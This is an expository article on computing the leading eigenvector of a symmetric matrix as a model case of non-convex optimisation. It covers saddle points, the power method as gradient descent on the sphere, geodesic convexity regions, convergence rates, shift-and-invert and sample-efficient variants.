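# Eigenvector problems as a model of non-convex optimisation in machine learning

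## Stationary points, saddle points and eigenvectors

Training a machine-learning model usually means choosing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to minimise some measure of error. The loss is the function that assigns an error to each choice of parameters. For neural networks and many other models, the loss is non-convex, and its graph can have several valleys of different depths, with peaks and passes between them. A method that only moves downhill therefore has no general guarantee of reaching the deepest valley. Such methods often do well in practice, and optimisation theorists have spent years trying to explain why.

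Finding the leading eigenvector of a symmetric matrix, the direction with the largest stretching factor, is a non-convex problem for which we can list every point where a downhill method could stop. The problem is old, useful in its own right, and simple enough to check a general theory against line by line.

### Gradient descent and convexity

The gradient of a loss f at a point x, written ∇f(x), is the list of its partial derivatives. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Gradient descent takes repeated steps the other way:

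xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇f(xₜ),

where η is the step size. The method comes to rest only where the gradient is zero, at a stationary point. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove how much one can expect from this rule without further assumptions about the shape of f. Suppose that f has a lower bound, that the gradients at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them, and that η is at most 1/L. Each step then lowers the loss by at least (η/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖². The total fall cannot exceed the gap between the starting value and the lower bound, so the squared gradients have a finite sum and the gradients must shrink to zero.

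*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) starts from a classical convergence rate. With η = 1/L, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε within L(f(x₀) − f*)/ε² steps, where f* is the lowest value of the loss. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Neither result guarantees a good solution, because a stationary point can be a local maximum.

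Convexity removes the difficulty. A function f is convex if, for all points x and y and every s between 0 and 1,

f(sx + (1 − s)y) ≤ s f(x) + (1 − s) f(y),

which means that a straight line between two points of the graph never dips below the graph. Suppose x is a local minimum of such a function, and some distant y has a lower value. The inequality forces every point on the segment from x towards y to lie lower than x, including points as close to x as one likes, so x was not a local minimum after all. Every local minimum of a convex function is therefore global, and if the function is differentiable the same holds for every stationary point. Linear regression and logistic regression have convex losses. Neural networks in general do not.

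### The Hessian and the kinds of stationary point

Distinguishing a local minimum from a local maximum requires second derivatives. The Hessian, ∇²f(x), is the square matrix of all second partial derivatives of the loss f. For a unit vector u, uᵀ∇²f(x)u is the curvature of the loss along u. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue (eigenvalues are defined below), the loss curves downwards in some direction.

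The standard example of a saddle point is the origin of f(x, y) = x² − y², whose graph looks like a mountain pass, rising along the x-axis and falling along the y-axis. The gradient (2x, −2y) is zero there, and the curvature is 2 along x and −2 along y. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η, so the method converges to the origin only from points exactly on the x-axis, such as (1, 0). From (1, 0.001) with η = 0.1, it moves towards the origin at first, but the y-coordinate keeps growing and passes 1 after 38 steps.

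| Hessian eigenvalues at a stationary point | Kind of point | Example, at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Local minimum | x² + y² |
| Some positive, some negative | Saddle point | x² − y² |
| All negative | Local maximum | −x² − y² |
| None negative, at least one zero | Undecided at second order | x² + y⁴ (a minimum), x² + y³ (not a minimum) |

A strict saddle is a stationary point where the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. This definition includes local maxima whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, because a minimisation method can stall near them and escape along a direction of negative curvature, as it can at other strict saddles. A second-order stationary point is a stationary point where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

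The last row of the table is the problematic case. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) uses x² + y³ to show that a second-order stationary point need not be a minimum. The loss falls as soon as y turns negative, but this can't be detected from the second derivatives at the origin. Gradient descent with a small step converges to the origin from anywhere with a small positive y. The bad starting points therefore fill a whole region, rather than just a line as they do for x² − y².

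### Eigenvectors, the power method and PCA

An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a non-zero vector v that A only scales, so that Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A symmetric n × n matrix has n mutually perpendicular unit eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ, with real eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. The leading eigenvector is v₁, and its sign is arbitrary because −v₁ is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The eigengap is λ₁ − λ₂, or λₖ − λₖ₊₁ for the top k eigenvectors. If λ₁ = λ₂, the leading direction is not unique.

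The Rayleigh quotient turns the search for v₁ into an optimisation problem. It is the ratio xᵀAx / xᵀx. For a unit vector x = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, the squares of the coefficients add up to one and

xᵀAx = λ₁c₁² + … + λₙcₙ².

On the unit sphere, xᵀAx is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It cannot exceed λ₁, and it equals λ₁ when all the weight is on v₁. Finding the leading eigenvector is therefore the same as maximising xᵀAx over the unit sphere or, written as a loss, minimising −xᵀAx there. The sphere is not a convex set, because the midpoint of v₁ and −v₁ is the origin, which is not on the sphere. Counting minimisers is a quicker way to see that the problem is not convex. Bandeira and colleagues show that a convex function has no minimiser, exactly one, or infinitely many, but with a positive eigengap the eigenvector problem has exactly two, v₁ and −v₁.

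The usual way to solve it is older than machine learning and does not look like optimisation at all. The power method runs as follows:

1. Pick a random unit vector x.
2. Replace x by Ax.
3. Rescale x to length one, and return to step 2 until x stops changing.

Take the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose eigenvalues are 3 and 1, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Starting from (1, 0) and leaving out the rescaling, repeated multiplication gives (2, 1), (5, 4), (14, 13) and (41, 40). After four steps the vector is within one degree of the diagonal. Every multiplication scales the v₁ part by 3 and the v₂ part by 1, so the tangent of the angle to v₁ shrinks by a factor of three each time. *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods* (2021) contains the general lemma: for a matrix with positive eigenvalues, one step multiplies the tangent by at most λ₂/λ₁.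 (If some eigenvalues are negative, adding a large enough multiple of the identity matrix makes them all positive and leaves the eigenvectors alone.)

The starting vector must therefore have some component along v₁, which a random vector has with probability one. The speed of convergence depends on the eigengap relative to λ₁. If λ₂ is half of λ₁, ten steps cut the tangent by a factor of a thousand, but if λ₂ is 99 per cent of λ₁, the same improvement can take 688 steps.

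The most common reason to want eigenvectors in data analysis is principal component analysis (PCA), which Bandeira and colleagues trace to a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson. Given data points x₁, …, xₙ with mean μ, PCA looks for the direction v along which the data vary most. The variance of the data along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv, where

Σ = (1/(n − 1)) Σₖ (xₖ − μ)(xₖ − μ)ᵀ

is the sample covariance matrix (the Σₖ on the right denotes a sum over the data points). That is a Rayleigh quotient, so the answer is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the best d directions are its top d eigenvectors. The same directions also minimise the squared distance between the data and their projections. By Pythagoras, each centred point's squared length splits into a part along the chosen directions and a part at right angles to them, so making one part large makes the other small.

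In a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, for example, PCA replaces the 784 numbers per image with a few dozen coordinates. A popular rule is to keep the components before a large eigengap, where the variance drops markedly. A full decomposition of a p × p covariance matrix takes on the order of p³ operations, which is impractical for large p. The power method only multiplies vectors by the matrix, so it also suits PageRank, the web-ranking algorithm associated with Google, whose (non-symmetric) matrix can have a billion rows.

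Some applications measure length with a second matrix B. This leads to the generalized eigenvector problem of finding v and λ such that Av = λBv, where A is symmetric and B is positive definite (symmetric with only positive eigenvalues).

### Spurious stationary points and spurious local minima

A spurious stationary point is any stationary point that is not a global optimum. A spurious local minimum is a local minimum whose value is higher than the global minimum. Research papers often call both "spurious", but the difference is crucial for the eigenvector problem.

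For the 2 × 2 matrix above, the loss −xᵀAx on the unit circle, with x = (cos θ, sin θ), equals −2 − sin 2θ. A point on a constrained set such as the circle is stationary when the gradient along the set is zero, which happens here at four angles. At 45° and 225°, where x is v₁ or −v₁, the loss is −3, its global minimum. At 135° and 315°, where x is v₂ or −v₂, the loss is −1, a maximum. In higher dimensions, every unit eigenvector is a stationary point on the sphere, and every one with an eigenvalue below λ₁ has a downhill direction towards v₁. A matrix with 1,000 distinct eigenvalues therefore gives 2,000 stationary points, of which 1,998 are spurious and none of those is a local minimum.

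### Worst-case hardness

This does not hold for general non-convex problems. Ma notes that finding a global minimum is NP-hard even for polynomials of degree four. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody has found one. Finding a local minimum is also NP-hard in the worst case.

*Benign cubic and quartic forms on the sphere* (Lasserre, 2026) compares polynomials on the unit sphere whose terms all have the same degree. The degree-two case is the eigenvector problem, which has no spurious local minima, but minimisation is already NP-hard in degree three. A degree-four example gives some idea of why. For a network, let Aᵢⱼ be 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. The maximum over the unit sphere of the sum of Aᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ² over all i and j is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group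 of nodes that all link to one another. Solving the quartic problem would therefore give ω, and finding ω is NP-hard.

These worst-case results allow for easy instances at every degree. Lasserre also gives families of cubic polynomials without spurious local minima, and some of these polynomials keep this property after any sufficiently small change to their coefficients. The practical task is then to find conditions that separate tractable problems from hard ones.

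### When second-order stationarity is enough

Jin and colleagues state the condition on which much of this field relies. If all local minima of a function are global minima, and all its other stationary points are strict saddles, then every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. The proof takes two lines. A second-order stationary point has no direction of negative curvature, so it is not a strict saddle and must be a local minimum. All local minima are global, so it is a global minimum. A loss with this property has a benign landscape. (Usage varies: Lasserre calls a polynomial benign if it merely lacks spurious local minima.)

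Both halves of the condition matter. The function x² + y³ has no local minima, so it trivially has no spurious ones, but gradient descent still gets stuck. Ma warns that the slogan "all local minima are global" can be misleadingly strong without the strict-saddle condition, because some functions that satisfy the slogan are still hard to optimise efficiently.

The proposition reduces the question of whether a point is a global minimum to a check of the gradient and Hessian at that point. In general, a point's surroundings are not enough to answer that question. Jin and colleagues list problems for which earlier work had established the condition under suitable assumptions, including matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table) and phase retrieval (recovering a signal from magnitudes alone). Their worked example is the leading eigenvector. Researchers still aim for the same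 guarantee, and *Stable Recovery and Benign Overparameterized Landscapes for Phase Retrieval* (2026) establishes it for one kind of noiseless optical measurement.

The proposition leaves out time. No algorithm reaches a gradient of exactly zero, so in practice one accepts a point where the gradient is shorter than some ε and no Hessian eigenvalue lies far below zero. How negative an eigenvalue can acceptably be depends on the problem. In the eigenvector example of Jin and colleagues, the curvature towards v₁ at a stationary point along v₂ is λ₂ − λ₁, which is minus the eigengap. If the eigengap is 0.001 and the test allows curvature down to −0.01, the test will accept v₂ as a solution, although v₂ is at right angles to the correct answer. A small eigengap therefore flattens the way out of the saddle, as well as slowing the power method.

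On the eigenvector problem, a researcher can compute v₁ separately, measure the angle to it at every step, and identify which stationary point caused a delay. On a neural network, a researcher who sees the loss level off can rarely tell whether the method has found a minimum, is moving slowly near a saddle or is crossing a plateau. *Efficient Optimization on the Euclidean Sphere* (2026) still uses the Rayleigh quotient as a test case for a new theory of gradient methods. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, observe that several important estimation problems are randomised versions or extensions of the eigenvector problem.

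It is less clear how far the resemblance extends. Ma describes the claim that losses in practical machine learning have mostly good local minima as a hypothesis, which has been proved for particular models but is generally hard to verify. The eigenvector problem proves that a non-convex loss with many stationary points can still be easy to optimise. It is not evidence that a given neural network has such a loss, so each extension needs its own justification for the comparison. In every case, the two main questions are what the stationary points are and how fast a gradient method reaches the right one.

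## The leading eigenvector on the unit sphere

On the unit sphere, the loss f(x) = −xᵀAx has minimum −λ₁, so the excess loss at x is λ₁ − xᵀAx. We write δ for the eigengap λ₁ − λ₂, and the spread is λ₁ − λₙ, the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues.

### The gradient along the sphere

Without the constraint, the gradient of f is −2Ax. Part of this vector usually points straight into or out of the sphere, and a move in that direction only changes the length of x. Subtracting that part leaves the gradient along the sphere:

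grad f(x) = −2(Ax − ρx), with ρ = xᵀAx.

The number ρ is the Rayleigh quotient at x. The gradient is zero exactly when Ax = ρx, that is, when x is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue ρ. The stationary points are therefore the unit eigenvectors of A.

Adding cI to A, where I is the identity matrix, raises every eigenvalue by c. It also adds cx to both Ax and ρx, so the gradient stays the same. This explains a difference between gradient descent and the power method that comes up later.

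### Curvature and the kinds of stationary point

The straightest paths on a sphere are its great circles. A great circle that leaves x in a perpendicular unit direction u consists of the points x cos t + u sin t. Substituting these points into f and differentiating twice at t = 0 gives the curvature of the loss in the direction u:

2(xᵀAx − uᵀAu).

The curvature of the loss at the eigenvector vᵢ in the direction of vⱼ is 2(λᵢ − λⱼ). The loss therefore curves upwards towards eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues and downwards towards those with larger ones. If the eigenvalues are all different, vᵢ has i − 1 downhill directions and n − i uphill ones, so v₁ is a minimum, vₙ is a maximum and the eigenvectors in between are saddle points.

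Take the diagonal matrix A with entries 3, 2 and 1, written diag(3, 2, 1), whose eigenvectors are the coordinate axes e₁, e₂ and e₃. It has six stationary points on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions:

| Stationary points | Loss | Curvatures | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and −e₁ | −3 | 2 towards e₂, 4 towards e₃ | Global minimum |
| e₂ and −e₂ | −2 | −2 towards e₁, 2 towards e₃ | Saddle point |
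| e₃ and −e₃ | −1 | −4 towards e₁, −2 towards e₂ | Maximum |

For a general symmetric matrix, the curvature towards v₁ at an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ below λ₁ is −2(λ₁ − λᵢ), which is negative. Every spurious stationary point is therefore a strict saddle, and the landscape is benign. This remains true when the eigengap is zero. The matrix diag(3, 3, 1) has a whole circle of global minima in the plane of e₁ and e₂, and the loss is flat along that circle, but the only spurious stationary points are e₃ and −e₃, where the curvature is −4 in every direction. (Stationary subspaces replace stationary points when one looks for several eigenvectors at once, as in the section on the generalized eigenvector problem.)

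### The power method as gradient descent

Gradient descent on the sphere takes a step against the gradient and then rescales the result to length one. Before rescaling, the new point is

xₜ − η grad f(xₜ) = xₜ + 2η(Axₜ − ρₜxₜ).

If ρₜ is positive and η = 1/(2ρₜ), the two multiples of xₜ cancel and leave Axₜ/ρₜ. Rescaling this to unit length gives Axₜ/‖Axₜ‖, which is one step of the power method. The power method is therefore gradient descent with a step size inversely proportional to the current Rayleigh quotient. Xu and Li (2021), in *On the Riemannian Search for Eigenvector Computation*, note the same identity for gradient ascent on ½xᵀAx, where the step size is 1/ρₜ.

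With positive eigenvalues, as noted earlier, each power step multiplies the tangent of the angle θ between x and v₁ by at most λ₂/λ₁. The reason is visible in the coefficients of x = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, since

tan θ = √(c₂² + … + cₙ²) / |c₁|.

A step multiplies each cᵢ by λᵢ, so the numerator of the tangent grows by a factor of at most λ₂ and the denominator by exactly λ₁. Each step therefore multiplies the tangent by at most λ₂/λ₁, which is 2/3 for diag(3, 2, 1). The tangent is 1.414 for a starting vector with three equal coordinates, and the first three steps reduce it to 0.745, 0.458 and 0.299. The first step multiplies it by less than 2/3 because the e₃ part shrinks faster than the e₂ part. After ten steps the angle is just under one degree.

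Other step sizes can converge faster than the power method's. A gradient step multiplies cᵢ by 1 + 2η(λᵢ − ρ) before rescaling. Close to v₁, ρ is almost λ₁, so the vᵢ part shrinks relative to the v₁ part by a factor of about |1 − 2η(λ₁ − λᵢ)|. For diag(3, 2, 1), the power method's step is 1/6 near the solution, and the largest of these factors is 2/3. A step of 1/4 reduces the largest factor to 1/2, and a step of 1/3 reduces it to 1/3.

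Adding 100 to all three eigenvalues makes the comparison much more lopsided. The power method's factor becomes 102/103, so halving the tangent takes about 71 steps. The gradients don't change, so gradient descent with a step of 1/4 still halves the tangent in a single step near the solution. For this reason, guarantees for gradient descent on the sphere usually depend on the size of the eigengap relative to the spread of the eigenvalues, whereas the power method's rate depends on its size relative to λ₁.

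### Why the problem is still not convex

The sphere is not a convex set, so the ordinary definition of convexity doesn't apply to functions on it. The natural substitute is geodesic convexity. A geodesic is a path that is as straight as the surface allows, and on the sphere the geodesics are great-circle arcs. A function is geodesically convex on a region if it is convex along every such arc in that region. Some non-convex problems are geodesically convex, and the eigenvector problem would be easier to analyse if it were one of them.

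The loss is not geodesically convex on the sphere. Along the great circle from v₁ to v₂, the loss at angle t is −λ₁ + δ sin²t, which curves upwards for the first 45 degrees and downwards for the next 90. More generally, only constant functions are geodesically convex on the whole sphere, because any function on the sphere repeats after each lap of a great circle, and a convex function that repeats in this way must be constant along the circle.

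The most one can hope for is a convex region around v₁. Alimisis and Vandereycken (2022), in *Geodesic Convexity of the Symmetric Eigenvalue Problem*, prove that f is geodesically convex at all points whose angle θ to v₁ satisfies

sin²θ ≤ δ/(δ + λ₁ − λₙ).

The result follows from bounding the two terms in the curvature formula. At angle θ, the Rayleigh quotient xᵀAx is at least λ₁ − (λ₁ − λₙ)sin²θ. A unit vector u perpendicular to x has a squared component of at most sin²θ along v₁, so uᵀAu is at most λ₂ + δ sin²θ. The curvature is therefore at least 2δ − 2(δ + λ₁ − λₙ)sin²θ, which is non-negative under the stated condition.

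For diag(3, 2, 1), the condition is sin²θ ≤ 1/3, or an angle of up to about 35 degrees. This region is large, but its angle shrinks with the square root of the eigengap. If the eigengap is one per cent of the spread λ₁ − λₙ, the guaranteed region extends less than six degrees from v₁. A better proof would not enlarge the region much, because at a point in the plane of v₁ and vₙ, the curvature in the direction of v₂ is 2δ − 2(λ₁ − λₙ)sin²θ, which is negative when sin²θ exceeds δ/(λ₁ − λₙ). For a small eigengap, this is almost the same angle as in the theorem.

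The dependence on the eigengap is easy to overlook. Alimisis and Vandereycken give a small counterexample to a 2021 paper by Ahn and Suarez, which claimed that the corresponding problem for several eigenvectors is convex out to 45 degrees regardless of the gap.

Shao and Chen (2023), in *Riemannian Acceleration with Preconditioning for symmetric eigenvalue problems*, describe a convex region by the value of the loss instead of the angle. Their paper concerns the smallest eigenvalue. For the largest, the corresponding region consists of the points near v₁ where xᵀAx is above the midpoint (λ₁ + λ₂)/2. For diag(3, 2, 1), where the midpoint is 2.5, the region reaches almost 45 degrees from e₁ in the direction of e₂, but only 30 degrees in the direction of e₃, where the loss rises faster. Neither this region nor the one described by angle contains the other.

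In either description, a theory that relies on convexity applies only once the method is near the answer. A random starting point on a high-dimensional sphere is almost at right angles to v₁, far outside any region where such a theory holds.

### What replaces convexity

Gradient descent can work without convexity at every point, as long as the gradient points roughly towards the solution and is large enough when the solution is far away. Alimisis and Vandereycken prove three inequalities that guarantee both conditions, and for a single eigenvector each proof takes only a few lines. We assume θ is less than 90 degrees. Since −v₁ is as good a solution as v₁, this excludes only points at right angles to v₁.

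Quadratic growth means that a point far from v₁ must have a noticeably higher loss. The excess loss is a sum over the other eigenvectors,

f(x) − f* = (λ₁ − λ₂)c₂² + … + (λ₁ − λₙ)cₙ²,

where f* = −λ₁. Every bracket is at least δ, and the squared coefficients add up to sin²θ, so the excess is at least δ sin²θ. With θ in radians, sin θ is at least 2θ/π in this range, which gives f(x) − f* ≥ (4/π²)δθ². A method that has brought the loss close to its minimum has therefore also brought x close to v₁, provided that the eigengap isn't tiny.

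Weak-quasi-convexity concerns the direction of the gradient. Convexity on a region would guarantee that the slope from any point to any other is at least as steep as their difference in loss requires. Here one asks for such a guarantee only in the direction of v₁, and accepts a weaker constant. Let u be the unit direction at x that leads to v₁ along the shortest arc. Since u = (v₁ − x cos θ)/sin θ, a short calculation gives the rate at which the loss falls in that direction:

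−grad f(x)ᵀu = 2(f(x) − f*)/tan θ.

The right-hand side is positive everywhere in the open hemisphere around v₁, except at points that are already optimal. Wherever it is positive, the downhill direction makes an acute angle with the direction of v₁. The eigengap does not appear in the formula, so this property holds even when the convex region shrinks to almost nothing. It weakens near the edge of the hemisphere, where all the other eigenvectors lie. As θ approaches 90 degrees, tan θ grows without limit and the slope towards v₁ falls to zero.

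Gradient dominance combines the two. (It also goes by the name of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.) The gradient is at least as long as its component along u, so its squared length is at least 4(f(x) − f*)²/tan²θ. Using quadratic growth in the form f(x) − f* ≥ δ sin²θ for one of the two factors yields

‖grad f(x)‖² ≥ 4δ cos²θ (f(x) − f*).

Alimisis and Vandereycken obtain a slightly smaller constant that also works for several eigenvectors. They credit Zhang, Reddi and Sra (2016) with the first version of the inequality on the sphere. If the factor in front of the excess loss were a fixed positive number, each well-chosen gradient step would remove a fixed fraction of the excess, as it does for a strongly convex function (one whose curvature stays above some positive level).

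The factor cannot stay away from zero on the whole sphere. Bresch and Melnyk (2026), in *Stochastic Rayleigh-Ritz Ascent*, explain that such an inequality would make every stationary point a global minimum, but v₂, …, vₙ are stationary points and not global minima. They prove a version with a fixed constant on a smaller region. Wherever the excess loss is at most ηδ, for some η between 0 and 1 (here η is not the step size), the squared gradient is at least 4(1 − η)δ times the excess loss. It makes sense that the excess loss in this region stays below δ, because δ is the excess loss at v₂, the lowest at any stationary point that is not a global minimum.

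### How fast gradient descent converges

Alimisis and Vandereycken use these inequalities to prove two convergence theorems for gradient descent that moves along great circles. The step size η may be at most cos θ₀ / (2(λ₁ − λₙ)), where θ₀ is the initial angle to v₁ in radians and 2(λ₁ − λₙ) is the objective's largest curvature on the sphere.

If the eigengap is positive, the angle after t steps satisfies

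θₜ² ≤ (1 − (8/π²)δη cos θ₀)ᵗ θ₀².

This is exponential convergence, which optimisation papers usually call linear: the error shrinks at least by a constant factor per step. With the largest permitted step, the number of steps to reach an angle ε is of the order of

((λ₁ − λₙ)/δ) · (1/cos²θ₀) · log(θ₀/ε).

Halving the eigengap doubles the bound. The factor 1/cos²θ₀ makes the bound larger when the starting point is near the edge of the hemisphere. For a random start, the bound depends on the dimension through this factor, which is covered in the section on leaving a saddle point.

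The bound is valid but loose. For diag(3, 2, 1), with a start 60 degrees from e₁ in the direction of e₂ and the largest permitted step, 1/8, the theorem guarantees an angle below one degree after 158 steps, but working through the iteration by hand shows that 17 are enough. Alimisis and Vandereycken also found their bounds valid but "rather conservative" on a 400 × 400 matrix from a discretised physics problem.

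If the eigengap may be zero, the theorem above still ensures that the angle to any given leading eigenvector does not grow, but it gives no rate. The second theorem instead bounds the excess loss, which after t steps of a fixed size in the same range is at most a constant times θ₀²/t. This convergence is algebraic, meaning the error falls like a power of the number of steps. To gain one more decimal place, the method may need ten times as many steps, whereas exponential convergence needs only a fixed number of extra steps.

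It makes sense that the guarantee moves from the vector to the loss. If λ₁ and λ₂ differ by a millionth, v₂ has nearly the same loss as v₁, and because the method can measure only the loss, it takes a very long time to separate them. v₂ would be an excellent answer for compressing data, but a wrong one for interpreting the leading direction.

Alimisis and Vandereycken looked for several eigenvectors of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix at once, with gaps of 0.99, 0.01, 0.000001 and zero. Convergence was clearly faster with the largest gap, but they saw no clear difference between a small gap and none.

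Convergence can be fast even when the eigengap is zero. For the matrix diag(3, 3, 1), each power step shrinks the e₃ part of x by a factor of three relative to the rest, so x quickly approaches a leading eigenvector in the plane of e₁ and e₂. The relevant quantity is the distance from λ₁ to the next distinct eigenvalue. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Eigenvector Computation* (2018) uses this generalized gap, written Δₚ, where p is the number of times λ₁ occurs. It proves that, with high probability, gradient descent from a random start takes at most on the order of min{(λ₁/Δₚ)² log(1/ε), 1/ε} steps.

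The 2018 bound depends on the square of the gap, which is worse than in the bound of Alimisis and Vandereycken, but it depends only logarithmically on the starting point, which is much better when that point is nearly orthogonal to v₁. In both results, the permitted step sizes depend on eigenvalues or angles that the user does not know in advance. Alimisis and Vandereycken remark that large steps from random starting points work in their experiments, though they do not fully explain why. They do prove that sufficiently small steps never increase the angle to v₁.

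### Shift-and-invert

A small gap slows down both the power method and gradient descent. Shift-and-invert, an old remedy, replaces A by (σI − A)⁻¹, where σ is slightly above λ₁. The new matrix has the same eigenvectors as A. Its eigenvalues, 1/(σ − λᵢ), are in the same order as before, but the largest is now much larger than the others because its denominator is close to zero.

Suppose λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.99. Each step of the power method on A multiplies the tangent by 0.99, so halving it takes 69 steps. With σ = 1.01, the two largest eigenvalues of the inverted matrix are 100 and 50, so a single step halves the tangent. In general, for σ = λ₁ + cδ, the factor per step is c/(c + 1). Xu and Li use a search procedure from earlier work that finds a shift with c between 1/4 and 3/2, so the factor is at most 3/5 however small the eigengap of A is.

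The difficulty is that each step now requires the vector (σI − A)⁻¹x, and inverting a large matrix is too expensive. But this vector is also the solution of an optimisation problem without constraints, namely to minimise

½zᵀ(σI − A)z − xᵀz

over all vectors z. Setting the gradient (σI − A)z − x to zero confirms it. The Hessian is σI − A, whose eigenvalues σ − λᵢ are all positive because σ is larger than λ₁. The problem is therefore convex. Shift-and-invert turns one non-convex problem on the sphere into a short series of convex problems in ordinary space.

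The small gap still matters, because the convex problems get harder to solve as σ approaches λ₁. The usual measure of this difficulty is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the example it is about 100 if the smallest eigenvalue is near zero. Plain gradient descent takes a number of steps proportional to the condition number, which would cancel the gain. Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, a standard method that adds momentum, takes a number proportional to its square root, which is about 10 here. The benefit of shift-and-invert thus comes from making the problem convex, so that well-understood accelerated methods apply.

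Xu and Li combine the shift with gradient ascent on the sphere and prove that about log(1/ε) outer steps suffice. They do not need exact solutions to the convex problems. Each one starts from a rescaled copy of the current vector, which is already a good guess, and it is enough to reduce the error by a roughly constant factor. The total cost is of the order of

√(λ₁/Δₚ) · log(1/ε)

steps of the inner method, with the generalized gap Δₚ from before. For a relative gap of one in ten thousand, the dependence on the gap contributes a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

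The Lanczos algorithm, a classical method that combines the results of all previous multiplications by A instead of only the last one, already has this rate. Xu and Li wanted an alternative because Lanczos is hard to adapt to random samples of the data, whereas many convex solvers work with samples. Their approach also allows a choice of step size. In their experiments, they chose it with the Barzilai–Borwein rule, which estimates the curvature from the last two steps, and their method clearly outperformed variants based on power steps. They also replaced the theoretical search for σ, which has many parameters to tune, with a few Lanczos steps that give an upper bound on λ₁. Their proof covers fixed step sizes, so it does not apply to the version that was fastest in practice.

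One can also accelerate directly on the sphere, as Shao and Chen do for the smallest eigenvalue. Their method improves the convergence factor per step from 1 − C/κ to 1 − C/√κ, where C is a constant and κ is the condition number of the eigenvector problem near its solution. (Without further tricks, κ is roughly the spread divided by the eigengap.) Their analysis relies on geodesic convexity, so it requires a starting vector close enough to the solution. Shift-and-invert avoids that restriction because its inner problems are convex everywhere.

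### Saving on the data

In PCA, A usually has the form DᵀD, where the rows a₁, …, aₙ of the matrix D are the data points (n is the number of data points here, not the dimension). Multiplying by A then uses every row, which takes much more computation than using a single random row. The convex problem above splits into an average of n terms, one for each row. *Faster eigenvector computation via shift-and-invert preconditioning*, a 2016 paper by Garber and colleagues, used this structure to solve the problem with variance reduction, a method that computes a full gradient from time to time and makes corrections with random rows in between, each requiring little computation.

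The average is convex, but a single term may not be, because it subtracts a large multiple of aᵢaᵢᵀ, which can make the curvature along aᵢ negative. Standard theorems on variance reduction assume that every term is convex. Garber and colleagues showed that the method still works because of the terms' special structure.

Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Samples in Variance Reduction*, reduce the number of rows that this approach needs. They count multiplications by the full matrix separately from row samples, and a parameter α governs the balance between them. Let g = (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁ be the relative eigengap and let s be the sum of all eigenvalues divided by λ₁, which is small when a few directions dominate the data. Up to logarithmic factors:

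- both the old and the new method use √(α/g) full multiplications;
- the old method uses s/√(α³g) row samples;
- the new method uses s/α² row samples.

The number of row samples falls by a factor of √(α/g). For example, with g = 0.0001 and α = 0.01, it falls from hundreds of thousands to tens of thousands, while both methods need on the order of 10 full multiplications.

The saving comes from reusing the same random rows. The method solves a sequence of √(α/g) subproblems, and the older analysis assumed fresh rows for each one. Reusing rows is normally risky because the second subproblem starts from the answer to the first, which depends on the rows drawn for it. The rows are then no longer random relative to the problem they are used to solve. Jin, Karmarkar and colleagues add a little random noise to each answer, enough to make it almost independent of the rows that produced it, and prove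 that the final output has nearly the same distribution as with fresh rows.

They know of no worst-case improvement in running time that follows directly from this result. The result could still help when the data are spread across several machines or kept in slow storage, where fetching a new row is much slower than reusing an old one. The random rows here come from a fixed, complete data set; the section on streaming covers the case where new data keep arriving.

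### Ascent in random planes

All of these methods multiply by A = DᵀD or by rows of D, so they need the transpose Dᵀ in some form. In computed tomography, where D simulates the X-ray measurements of an object, software often replaces the transpose with a faster approximation. The power method then uses the wrong matrix, so it may not converge, or it may return an estimate far from the correct one.

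Random-plane ascent only needs products with D. Let v be the current unit vector, in d dimensions:

1. Pick a random unit vector x perpendicular to v.
2. Compute Dv and Dx, and from them the three inner products of these vectors with themselves and each other.
3. Find the best unit vector in the plane of v and x, which only requires the leading eigenvector of a 2 × 2 matrix made of those inner products.
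4. Replace v by that vector and return to step 1.

The Rayleigh quotient never decreases, because v itself is one of the candidates in step 3. Earlier work proved that the method converges but guaranteed only an algebraic rate, although convergence looked exponential in experiments. Bresch and Melnyk prove that the expected excess loss decays exponentially when the eigengap is positive.

Their proof has two stages. A random direction captures on average a fraction 1/(d − 1) of the squared gradient, and gradient dominance relates the gradient to the excess loss. Once the excess is at most ηδ, each step therefore multiplies it, in expectation, by at most

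1 − (1 − η)δ / ((d − 1)(λ₁ − λ_d)),

where the eigenvalues are those of DᵀD. For η = 1/2, this region begins where the Rayleigh quotient passes (λ₁ + λ₂)/2, the same threshold as in Shao and Chen's convex region, although Bresch and Melnyk do not use convexity at all.

The other stage is the wait before the method enters this region. From any position, the next random plane has a positive probability of passing close enough to v₁, so the chance of still being outside shrinks exponentially. But that probability can be extremely small. With 100 dimensions, an eigengap of a tenth of the spread and η = 1/2, its lower bound is below 10⁻⁶⁵. At such sizes, the global rate is exponential only in a formal sense. Bresch and Melnyk report that their numerical trials converge much faster than this bound suggests.

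The factor d − 1 in the local rate, however, cannot be improved in general for this method. They give an example in which all eigenvalues except the first are equal, and the expected excess loss is multiplied by exactly 1 − 1/(d − 1) at each step. With 1,000 dimensions, halving it takes about 700 steps. The power method's factor, λ₂/λ₁, does not depend on the dimension. It is an open problem whether some other method without access to the transpose can avoid this dependence.

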